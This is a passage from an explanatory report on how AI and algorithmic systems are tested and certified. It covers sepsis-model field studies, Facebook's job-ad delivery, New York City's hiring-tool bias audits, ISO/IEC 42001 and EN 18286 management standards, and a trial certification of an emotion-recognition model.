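This time the developer's figures held up, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But a hospital could not have worked out its cut-off from another hospital's results. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Even at a cut-off of 14, Michigan had nearly seven false alarms for every correct one.

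The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before they had a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

Live alerts are also hard to evaluate, because a doctor who treats a flagged patient early may prevent the sepsis and make a correct alert look false. That probably didn't happen often in this study, since sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels. The study measured how well the model predicted sepsis and did not test whether its alerts saved lives.

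### Facebook's delivery of job advertisements

Hospitals hold the records for such studies, but an outsider who wants to know how Facebook distributes job advertisements has to buy some and check who sees them. Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, did this in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. It did not target either sex, and it used Facebook's statistics to see who had been shown each advertisement. Advertisements for mechanics were shown mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. In the British test, published in 2021, 96% of the people who saw the mechanic advertisement were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women.

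The experiment measures the outcome but does not identify its cause. Women may click less often on advertisements for mechanics, or other advertisers may pay more to reach women. The effect matters more than the mechanism for a finding of indirect discrimination, because a neutral practice can be unlawful if it puts one sex at a disadvantage without good justification.

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Facebook's owner, Meta, should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). On 10 October, France's Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found indirect sex discrimination. It gave Meta three months to outline corrective measures (Kumararajah, *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new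 era of accountability*).

Meta rejected the French decision, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In 2023, Meta had told CNN that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. But Global Witness hadn't targeted either sex, so this restriction doesn't address the complaint, which is about how Facebook's algorithm chooses among the people an advertiser could reach. Neither body's decision is legally binding.

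### New York City's published audits

Since July 2023, New York City has allowed employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, 2021). Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

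For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Groups are compared by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the city's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 black applicants (44%), so the ratio for black applicants is 0.84. It selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. Ratios for such small groups are unreliable, so auditors may omit them for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

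For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this measure can miss a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.25.

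The law sets no pass mark. It doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool rejects qualified people. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the law leaves much of the method to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if they rely on its output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, so one employer may need an audit while another using the same tool does not.

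For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The searches and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may not use a tool the law covers or may have decided that its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

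Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools' results may have been that even across groups, but employers also had a reason to hide bad ones. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

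*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection, with less favourable results. Of the 116 audits it found that were published by November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if each had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

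The audits were poor. More than half reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. Some used invented applicants, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator.

### Enforcement of Local Law 144

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The city had told Columbia News Service that it had received no complaints (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).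 This may be partly because calls were misrouted and because rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored them.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits that the law requires. Enforcement may become stricter, because the department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) also lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities.

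The law did put figures on the public record that nobody could have studied before, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. It is unknown whether discrimination fell, because employers didn't have to publish figures from before the law or any comparison with human recruiters.

Connecticut has since chosen a different approach. From October 2027, employers there must notify people about these tools but need not commission bias audits, though courts may consider evidence of testing in discrimination cases (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

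### Missing group labels

Many applicants decline to say which group they belong to. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, race or sex was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed. They calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group and that the tool had either rejected or selected all of them.

The city's example has 250 people with missing data. If all of them were black and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 170 of 640 black applicants, and the ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it selected all 250 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumption. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing people had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

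Outsiders usually know even less. Facebook's statistics for advertisers show an audience's sex and age but not its ethnic make-up, so Global Witness could not have run the same test for ethnicity. Without such data, researchers often infer sex from first names, and ethnicity from surnames and addresses.

The usual method for estimating ethnicity starts with the surname and then adjusts for the address. Suppose people with a certain surname are split evenly between groups A and B, so the odds are 1 to 1. If one of them lives in a neighbourhood that contains 3% of the region's group B and 1% of its group A, the odds that the person belongs to group B rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It works best where the groups have distinctive surnames or live apart. The same connection between address and ethnicity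 led Illinois to forbid employers to use ZIP codes as proxies for protected groups.

If the tester labels everyone with this surname and neighbourhood as group B, a quarter of the labels will be wrong. Let rA and rB be the true selection rates. Suppose a share a of the people labelled A, and a share b of those labelled B, really belong to that group. If the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions within each group, the tester will measure these rates:

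labelled A: a × rA + (1 − a) × rB

labelled B: b × rB + (1 − b) × rA

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × (rA − rB)

With true rates of 50% and 35%, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the tester measures 48.5% and 39.5%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. A tester who knows a and b, perhaps from a survey of some of the applicants, can divide the 9 points by 0.6 and recover the true gap.

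The correction for mislabelled groups fails when the labelling errors are related to the tool's decisions. Suppose group B has 1,000 applicants. The tool selects 25% of the 600 who live in mostly group B neighbourhoods and 50% of the 400 who live elsewhere, or 35% overall. It selects 50% of group A, so the true gap is 15 points. A tester who infers group from address labels only the first 600 as group B and counts the other 400 as group A, which gives a measured gap of 25 points. Without some reliable labels, the tester can't tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

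The EU's restrictions on sensitive data cover ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so comparing men with women is legally simpler. Inferring ethnicity doesn't necessarily avoid the rules, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can count as sensitive.

The AI Act permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The 2026 amendment placed this permission in Article 4a. Providers and deployers that rely on it must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The permission doesn't cover journalists, campaigners or academics, who need another legal basis, and it doesn't oblige applicants to state their ethnicity.

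### Outcomes nobody observes

Even with perfect group labels, a tester may not know which decisions were mistakes. A lender can see whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which outcomes become known.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the lender approves 600, and 540 of those repay. The precision is 90%. The true positive rate also depends on how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. It is 100% if none would have, and 57% (540 out of 940) if all would have. The false positive rate is uncertain for the same reason. A lender can therefore use its ordinary records to compare groups by selection rate and precision, but not by equal opportunity or equalised odds.

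The sepsis studies mostly avoid this problem, because hospital records show which patients developed sepsis without an alert. In hiring, an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so the laboratory in the earlier example relied on a panel's opinions.

A lender can estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid by approving some of them at random. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 28 repay, it can estimate that 280 of the 400 would have repaid, which puts the true positive rate at 66%. With only 40 loans, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 62% to 71%. The experiment also leaves the lender with 12 bad loans and 12 people with debts they couldn't repay.

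Differences between loan officers are a cheaper source of evidence. If a lender assigns applications to officers at random, and one officer approves 80% while another approves 60%, the first officer's records show whether some applicants the second would have rejected repaid their loans. The records contain no repayment data on applicants whom every officer would reject. Lenders can also check whether a rejected applicant repaid a similar loan elsewhere, but applicants whom another lender accepted may be safer borrowers than the other rejected applicants.

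### Why the evidence arrives late

Researchers can test a tool in a laboratory before anyone buys it, but a field study is possible only after enough people have used the tool and their outcomes are known. Outcomes take hours or days to emerge for sepsis but years for a loan. Researchers then need access to the records and time to analyse them. The Michigan study appeared three years after Epic released its first model. The four-system study of the second version appeared more than three years after that version's release, although one of the health systems needed only two months of data. The European rulings on Facebook came about four years after Global Witness published its British test.

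By then, the product may have changed. Gerchick and colleagues compared 2023 and 2024 audits of the same hiring tools but often could not tell whether a new result reflected a new version, because the reports lacked version numbers.

A hospital can shorten the delay by running a model silently, so that it scores current patients without showing doctors the results. The health systems in the 2026 study did this with Epic's old model while the new one raised the alerts. A silent trial uses the hospital's own patients and equipment, and the model can't affect anyone's treatment while the hospital chooses a cut-off, but the trial can't show how doctors will respond to the alerts.

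Hospitals can also be slow to act on the evidence. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

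## Certifying management procedures

Finding a fault in an AI system does little good unless somebody is responsible for acting on it. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023, requires organisations that provide, develop or use AI to assign responsibilities, set policies, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, more than 100 organisations are working towards a certificate with BSI, one of several certifiers.

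### From scope to surveillance visits

Suppose the hiring vendor wants a certificate. It first decides what its management system covers, which could be the whole company or only the team that builds the tool. It then reviews the 38 controls in an annex to the standard, which address areas such as data quality, testing and information for users. In a statement of applicability, the vendor lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out the others.

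ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets the rules for certifiers. An auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year in work related to AI. Together, the members of an audit team must understand risk assessment, data quality and bias. Until the end of 2027, a lead auditor may count three information security audits in place of three AI management audits. The certifier may not advise its client on AI or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits under another name.

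ISO/IEC 42006 also has a compulsory annex on audit time. NSAI, the Irish standards authority, outlines the calculation for its clients. The certifier counts the employees involved in the AI life cycle and uses that number to set a base time. It then adjusts the base time by a percentage, based on scores for factors such as regulation of the client's sector, the complexity of its systems, high-risk uses and reliance on outside suppliers. In an invented example, a vendor with 20 such employees might have a base time of six days, which a 25% increase would raise to seven and a half.

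Because the calculation starts from staff numbers, two firms with equal staff get the same base time even if one firm's tool screens ten million applicants and the other's screens a thousand. The audit is also short compared with the work of measuring a system. If the panel in the laboratory test spent five minutes on each of its 1,000 applications, the reading alone would take more than ten working days.

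The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the vendor's documents, including its AI policy, risk assessments, statement of applicability and internal audit reports, and point out any gaps. In stage 2, they check whether people do what the documents describe. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to interview staff and observe the work as well as read records. They would probably ask a senior manager about objectives and resources, developers and testers about the latest release, and support staff about complaints. They might also pick one release and follow it through the files, from the risk assessment to the test results and the signed approval.

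A vendor may get its certificate without the auditors ever seeing the tool's code or data. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the vendor considers any information too confidential to show, and ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code and raw data as examples. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the vendor arranges access.

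Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision. The auditors then return for surveillance visits, typically once a year, and the vendor has to recertify every three years.

The certificate names the organisation, the standard, the scope and the period of validity. It must also identify the version of the statement of applicability and state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The vendor can therefore advertise a certified management system but can't put a certification mark on the hiring tool. An employer who wants to know whether the vendor adopted the control on testing has to ask for the statement of applicability, because the certificate only needs to give the statement's version.

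### Choosing the pass mark

That control, A.6.2.4, concerns verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The organisation must define and document these checks and specify criteria for using them. The accompanying guidance suggests covering test methods, how well the test data represent the intended use, and the conditions for release. It also mentions acceptable error rates, but the organisation decides what is acceptable.

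The laboratory's results for the hiring tool show how much depends on that decision:

| Condition for release | Result | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of at least 80% | 85% | Pass |
| False positive rates for men and women within five points | 10% and 10% | Pass |
| True positive rates for men and women within five points | 80% and 60% | Fail |
| Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.68 | Fail |

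A vendor could satisfy the control by adopting the first two conditions, recording the results and having the right manager approve the release. Another vendor could also satisfy it by adopting the last two, finding that the same tool fails and holding the tool back.

An auditor can still object to some choices of metric. ISO/IEC 42001 requires vendors to assess how a system could affect people. If a vendor's assessment lists discrimination against women as a risk but its test plan measures only overall accuracy, the auditor can record that the plan ignores a risk the vendor identified. Objecting is much harder if the plan compares false positive rates for women and men, because the vendor can say it tested for discrimination, and the standard doesn't require it to compare true positive rates instead.

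### The first harmonised standard for the AI Act

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, a standard for quality management systems, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the European Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks a standard's content against the EU AI Act before citing it.

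EN 18286 has a narrow legal effect, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that it "changes everything." The same announcement ties the standard to Article 17 of the Act, on providers' quality management systems. A table in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for comment, lists the parts of the Act that each clause covers. These include most of Article 17, the basic duty to draw up technical documentation, and the duty to monitor a system after it goes on sale. They do not include Article 10, on data and bias, or Article 15, on accuracy and robustness.

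The omission matters because the Act, as originally adopted (European Union, 2024), grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A vendor that follows EN 18286 therefore gets no presumption that its tool is accurate enough or treats women fairly.

The draft of EN 18286 requires providers to specify how accurate and robust each system must be for its purpose, and to test whether it is. Their test plans must be reproducible and contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, because providers can't decide after a test what counts as a pass. But they still set the limits themselves. According to CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), a preview of the draft, they may also choose how to demonstrate compliance with the Act's requirements on accuracy and data. They can use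 harmonised standards, specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or a technical solution of their own. Separate standards on bias and on accuracy and robustness are still in draft.

The two management standards have different aims but overlap a good deal, and the draft of EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
| --- | --- | --- |
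| Intended users | Organisations that provide, develop or use AI | Providers, mainly of high-risk systems |
| Aim | Responsible management of AI, given the organisation's own objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Choice of controls | The organisation selects controls and justifies omissions | The provider must meet all the requirements that apply to it |
| Presumption under the AI Act | None | Yes, for the requirements it covers |
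| Pass mark for accuracy or fairness | None | None |

Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final AI Act, which kept the standard out of the harmonisation process. One obstacle, Smith explains, is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets providers choose their controls, and a harmonised standard may not leave such decisions to their discretion. EN 18286 also defines quality as compliance with the law, whereas the general quality standard, ISO 9001, includes what customers expect. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women quickly and cheaply might satisfy an employer, but that satisfaction would not make it a good product under EN 18286.

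### Who assesses a high-risk system

The presumption comes from following the standard, so a provider doesn't need a certificate to benefit from it. For most uses in Annex III of the AI Act, including hiring, the provider assesses itself through a procedure called internal control. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The provider may pay an outside auditor to look for mistakes before it signs, but the Act doesn't require this.

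A provider of a biometric system listed in Annex III, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or Commission specifications covering the requirements. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. Smith describes outside assessment of biometric identification as compulsory. For now that is right in practice, because the only harmonised standard concerns management and does not cover data, accuracy or robustness.

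Besides reading the provider's documentation, the notified body can obtain the training, validation and test data where it needs them. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests of its own, as appropriate. It can ask for access to the model itself only after exhausting other reasonable ways of checking compliance. The Act doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so two notified bodies could test the same face recognition system, get the same figures and disagree about whether it should pass.

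AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws generally goes through the assessment those laws require. For medical devices, a notified body carries out this assessment for all but the lowest-risk products.

### How a certified vendor can sell a faulty tool

One team can follow the same procedures for two products and get very different results. Suppose the hiring vendor builds one tool for nursing jobs and another for airline pilots. The nursing tool's training data include thousands of women, while the pilot tool's include 12. Both tools come from the same certified organisation, but the pilot tool may make far more mistakes about women. The vendor may also have left the pilot tool out of the certificate's scope, so a buyer has to check that the scope includes the product on offer.

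The freedom to set thresholds causes a separate problem, even if the auditors examine every file for the right product. An auditor who thinks a 20-point gap in true positive rates is too large has no figure in ISO/IEC 42001 to cite against it. Nessler and colleagues wanted compulsory statistical testing to remedy this kind of omission.

Auditors also read only some of the files. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to tell the client at the closing meeting that their evidence came from a sample and is therefore uncertain. Suppose the vendor has released 40 updates and skipped the comparison between men and women for four of them. If the auditors pick five updates at random, the chance that they find none of the four is:

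(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 57%

With 15 updates, the chance falls to 14%. Experienced auditors can do better than random selection by choosing the riskiest updates, but they need to know which ones those are. Even a larger sample would show only whether the vendor had followed its own plan.

Finally, the tool can change after the auditors leave. A vendor that updates it every month will release about a dozen versions between annual audits. If the tool is built on another company's language model, that company may change the model too. The auditors can discover at their next visit that an update was never properly tested, but by then employers will have used it to reject applicants.

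### The case for certifying procedures

Changes between visits are an even greater problem for a test certificate, which covers only the version tested. Under the draft of EN 18286, the provider must validate a system before release, even after modifications too small to count as substantial under the Act. No laboratory could reasonably repeat a full outside assessment for every monthly update. An auditor can check that the provider has competent testers, a test plan and a rule against releasing versions that fail. If all three are in place, they will also cover future versions.

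Procedures also determine what happens when evidence of a fault arises. Under the draft, a provider that discovers a breach of the requirements must find the cause, consider whether other systems share the problem, correct it, and check whether the correction worked. It must also inform the companies that use the system, where relevant, and tell them if it is withdrawing or disabling the system. The Michigan study could not oblige anyone to act, but if the makers of the first Epic sepsis model had been under such rules, it would probably have triggered an investigation and a warning to other hospitals.

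People discover many faults only once a system is in use, as with the health algorithm that predicted costs. The draft therefore requires instructions for use to include, where applicable, ways for the people affected to contribute to monitoring. For a hiring tool, that might mean giving rejected applicants somewhere to report errors. The draft also recommends consulting affected groups before and during development, and gives the example of asking workers' representatives what effects to look for in a recruitment system. Consultation can help because developers test only for problems that someone has thought of. With the health algorithm, a nurse or a patient might have asked much earlier whether spending was a sensible stand-in for illness.

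Smaller requirements can make tests more useful. For example, the provider must be able to identify each version of a system and link that version to its documentation. Such a rule would have made New York's bias audits easier to compare from year to year.

There is also a good argument for leaving thresholds open. Fairness metrics conflict, the harm from an error varies between uses, and a single limit for all AI systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others. A management standard can at least require a named person to choose a limit, give reasons and defend the choice later. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the benefit to consumers similarly, as translating legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

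These arguments show that a vendor needs good procedures. They are less convincing as a reason for an employer to rely on the certificate alone, because the benefits all depend on the vendor choosing suitable tests and taking the results seriously. An auditor can confirm that a manager approved the limit of five points for false positive rates, but would need to know about hiring to notice that the limit on true positive rates is missing. Even where no single threshold suits every use, a law or standard could set one for a particular use, such as CV screening.

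### Evidence from other industries

No study appears to have compared the error rates, bias or incidents of AI systems from organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 with those of systems from similar uncertified organisations. BSI promotes certification as a way to strengthen risk management and customer confidence, but gives no figures on how its clients' systems perform. The standard is less than three years old, so hardly any organisation can have completed a full certification cycle.

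The closest evidence comes from older management standards, and it applies to AI only by analogy. Certification to ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, also relies on auditing an organisation's procedures, without setting a pass mark for its products or pollution. But factories usually change more slowly than software, and defects and emissions are often easier to measure than unfair decisions.

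Selection can bias all such studies. Suppose 10% of certified vendors and 20% of uncertified ones sell a tool with a serious fault. Certification may have halved the rate, or careful vendors may have been more likely to apply, and 10% of them already had faulty tools before certification. Researchers can compare firms of similar size, age and past performance, but they can't easily match them on how much their managers care about quality.

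Levine and Toffel published one of the larger studies of ISO 9001 in 2010, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard were much more likely to survive than matched companies that did not. Adopters that survived also had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. These results don't show that customers received fewer defective products.

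Terlaak and King found in 2006 that American factories grew faster after certification to ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. Improvements in their operations did not explain the growth, which was greater where buyers had more trouble getting information about suppliers. This suggests that certification attracted customers by reassuring them. The reassurance may have been justified, since well-run factories could have been more likely to get certified.

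The evidence on ISO 14001 is closer to the question about AI systems, because researchers can measure a factory's emissions. In a 2005 study of over 3,000 American facilities subject to air pollution law, Potoski and Prakash reported that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after they allowed for each facility's record of emissions and legal compliance and modelled its decision to become certified. The result depends on that model being correct, but it is evidence that a standard without performance limits can accompany better performance. However, American air pollution law set its own limits for these facilities, and inspectors enforced them.

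Selection matters less to a buyer than to a regulator. If careful vendors are more likely to get certified, an employer can use the certificate to find them, even if certification did not change how they work. A regulator that made certification compulsory would lose this benefit, because careless vendors would then have certificates too.

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how badly a certified quality system can fail. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system as a notified body under EU medical device law. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A British expert review in 2012 put the risk of rupture or leakage at two to six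 times that of other brands. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

In a later case about the certifier's liability, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The court held in 2017 that the law of the time placed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but did require them to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

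The PIP case shows that auditors can approve a quality system for years without finding out what is in the product. It is weak evidence of how often certified firms sell bad products, because PIP deceived its auditors, whereas a hiring vendor may sincerely believe in its tool. A laboratory test might also have missed the fraud. If PIP had chosen the samples, it could have sent implants with the approved gel, just as a software vendor could send a laboratory a specially prepared version. To prevent this, the tester would have had to take implants from the production line or from hospitals.

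The EU kept audits of quality systems after the scandal but added checks on the product. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to the manufacturer at least once every five years and test a sample of its devices or production. The AI Act, by contrast, allows a notified body to run additional tests during its periodic audits but does not require them, and a hiring vendor that assesses itself has no notified body.

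## Certification schemes that test the system

Some schemes assess a particular AI system instead of the vendor's procedures. For the hiring tool, an assessor might measure error rates or require the vendor to measure and report them. But most of these schemes still let the vendor choose the pass mark, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Face recognition is the main exception, because the task is narrow and testers can run every product on the same images.

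### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, give a procedure for assessing one AI application at a time. Their catalogue comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, and covers six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In each area, the developer or an assessor works through these steps:

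1. Rate the harm that a fault could cause as low, medium or high. If the rating is low, skip the area.
2. Otherwise, identify the risks and state how much remaining risk would be acceptable.
3. Choose metrics, set a target range for each, and justify both.
4. Record the measures taken against each risk, with the results of any tests.
5. Compare the results with the targets and weigh the shortfalls, including conflicts between areas.

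The vendor of a hiring tool would have to name the groups the tool might disadvantage, including groups defined by combinations of characteristics. An appendix lists 19 definitions of fairness, among them equalised odds, predictive parity and counterfactual fairness. The vendor must justify its choice and explain how it dealt with any conflict between definitions. For example, a vendor that compared only false positive rates would have to explain in writing why that was the right comparison. The vendor must also test both the model and the complete application, since a later step such as a cut-off can produce unfair results even when the model is fair. These requirements are more demanding than those of ISO/IEC 42001.

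The catalogue contains no thresholds, because Poretschkin and colleagues wanted it to work for every kind of AI application. Their example is handwriting recognition, where a mistake matters less in a program that suggests how to finish a word than in one that verifies signatures on contracts.

A system can miss a target and still pass the assessment if the gap is reasonably small and the developer shows that closing it would cause problems elsewhere. The assessor may rely on the developer's documents or run independent tests, which give more assurance. Two vendors could both pass on very different evidence.

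### An emotion-recognition system that passed

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) tries the catalogue on RIOT, an art installation that shows an interactive film. A webcam records the viewer's face, a model classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the classification determines how the film continues.

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes how an AI system failed a first attempt at certification using one of these catalogues. Working from published documents, Autischer and colleagues judged that the system performed well enough but lacked robustness tests, and that nobody had defined metrics or groups for assessing fairness. The original developers had moved on, so nobody could fix these problems. They also found the catalogue slow to use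 and some of its questions nearly identical. The catalogue focuses on documentation and never directly addresses the code.

For the second attempt, they rebuilt the model so they could change it. They assessed only reliability and fairness, although they had also rated autonomy and data protection as medium risks. After measuring the rebuilt model, they designed a larger network, added a third collection of photographs, and trained the new version on images with simulated headscarves, poor lighting and blur.

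| | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Confidence here is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over all four answers:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Entropy for four emotions is highest, at ln(4) or 1.386, when each gets a probability of 25%. The rebuilt model's entropy was very close to that maximum, although the model was right more than half the time, compared with a quarter for random guessing. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the documented accuracy had hidden a serious reliability problem, which only technical testing revealed.

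The 27% may say little about the model's actual uncertainty, however. They had trained it with a loss that depends on the relative sizes of its four outputs but not on their overall scale. Suppose the outputs for a photograph are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. Softmax, the usual way of turning outputs into probabilities, gives the first emotion:

e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 3) ≈ 27%

If the outputs were 10, 0, 0 and 0, the model would choose the same emotion and have the same training loss, but its confidence would be over 99.9%. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated confidence. If they used softmax, the low figure may only reflect small outputs. The probabilities would still be useless for deciding when to trust an answer, so the test found a fault, though perhaps not the one the paper describes.

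The fault may not have existed in the original system either. The original model had 15,640 adjustable parameters, according to the first paper, while the rebuilt one had about 1,700, according to the second. Autischer and colleagues treat the two as equivalent because they were studying the certification process, but the difference makes it harder to tell what the original documents failed to show.

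The improved model, by contrast, seems overconfident. If its accuracy and confidence were measured on the same images, it overstates its chance of being right by 10.5 points on average, and its expected calibration error is at least 0.105, however the tester chooses the bins. But its average confidence, 78.7%, is almost identical to its accuracy on its training images, 78.75%, so the researchers may have measured confidence on those. Either way, the rise in confidence doesn't by itself make the model more reliable, although the paper suggests it does. A model that was 100% confident in every answer would have an entropy of zero even if half its answers were wrong.

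The original image collections had no demographic labels, so the researchers used a program called FairFace to estimate people's race, sex and age. The improved model was 69.8% accurate for women and 66.2% for men. It was nearly 70% accurate for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African American people. If FairFace made labelling errors unrelated to the model's mistakes, the true gaps are probably somewhat larger.

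Accuracy was 45.6% for people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. Autischer and colleagues left this gap because they couldn't find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledge that it would need fixing before the system could be certified for other uses. Yet their summary of the assessment describes the demographic gaps as acceptable in all tested categories. The catalogue lists age among the typical grounds of discrimination.

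A small sample is unlikely to explain the poor result for older people. The paper doesn't state how many of them were in the test, but an accuracy of exactly 45.61% requires at least 57 images, with 26 correct. The 95% interval for a sample of that size runs from about 33% to 58%, and a larger sample would narrow it. Even the upper end is below the 60% minimum that the researchers set for overall accuracy.

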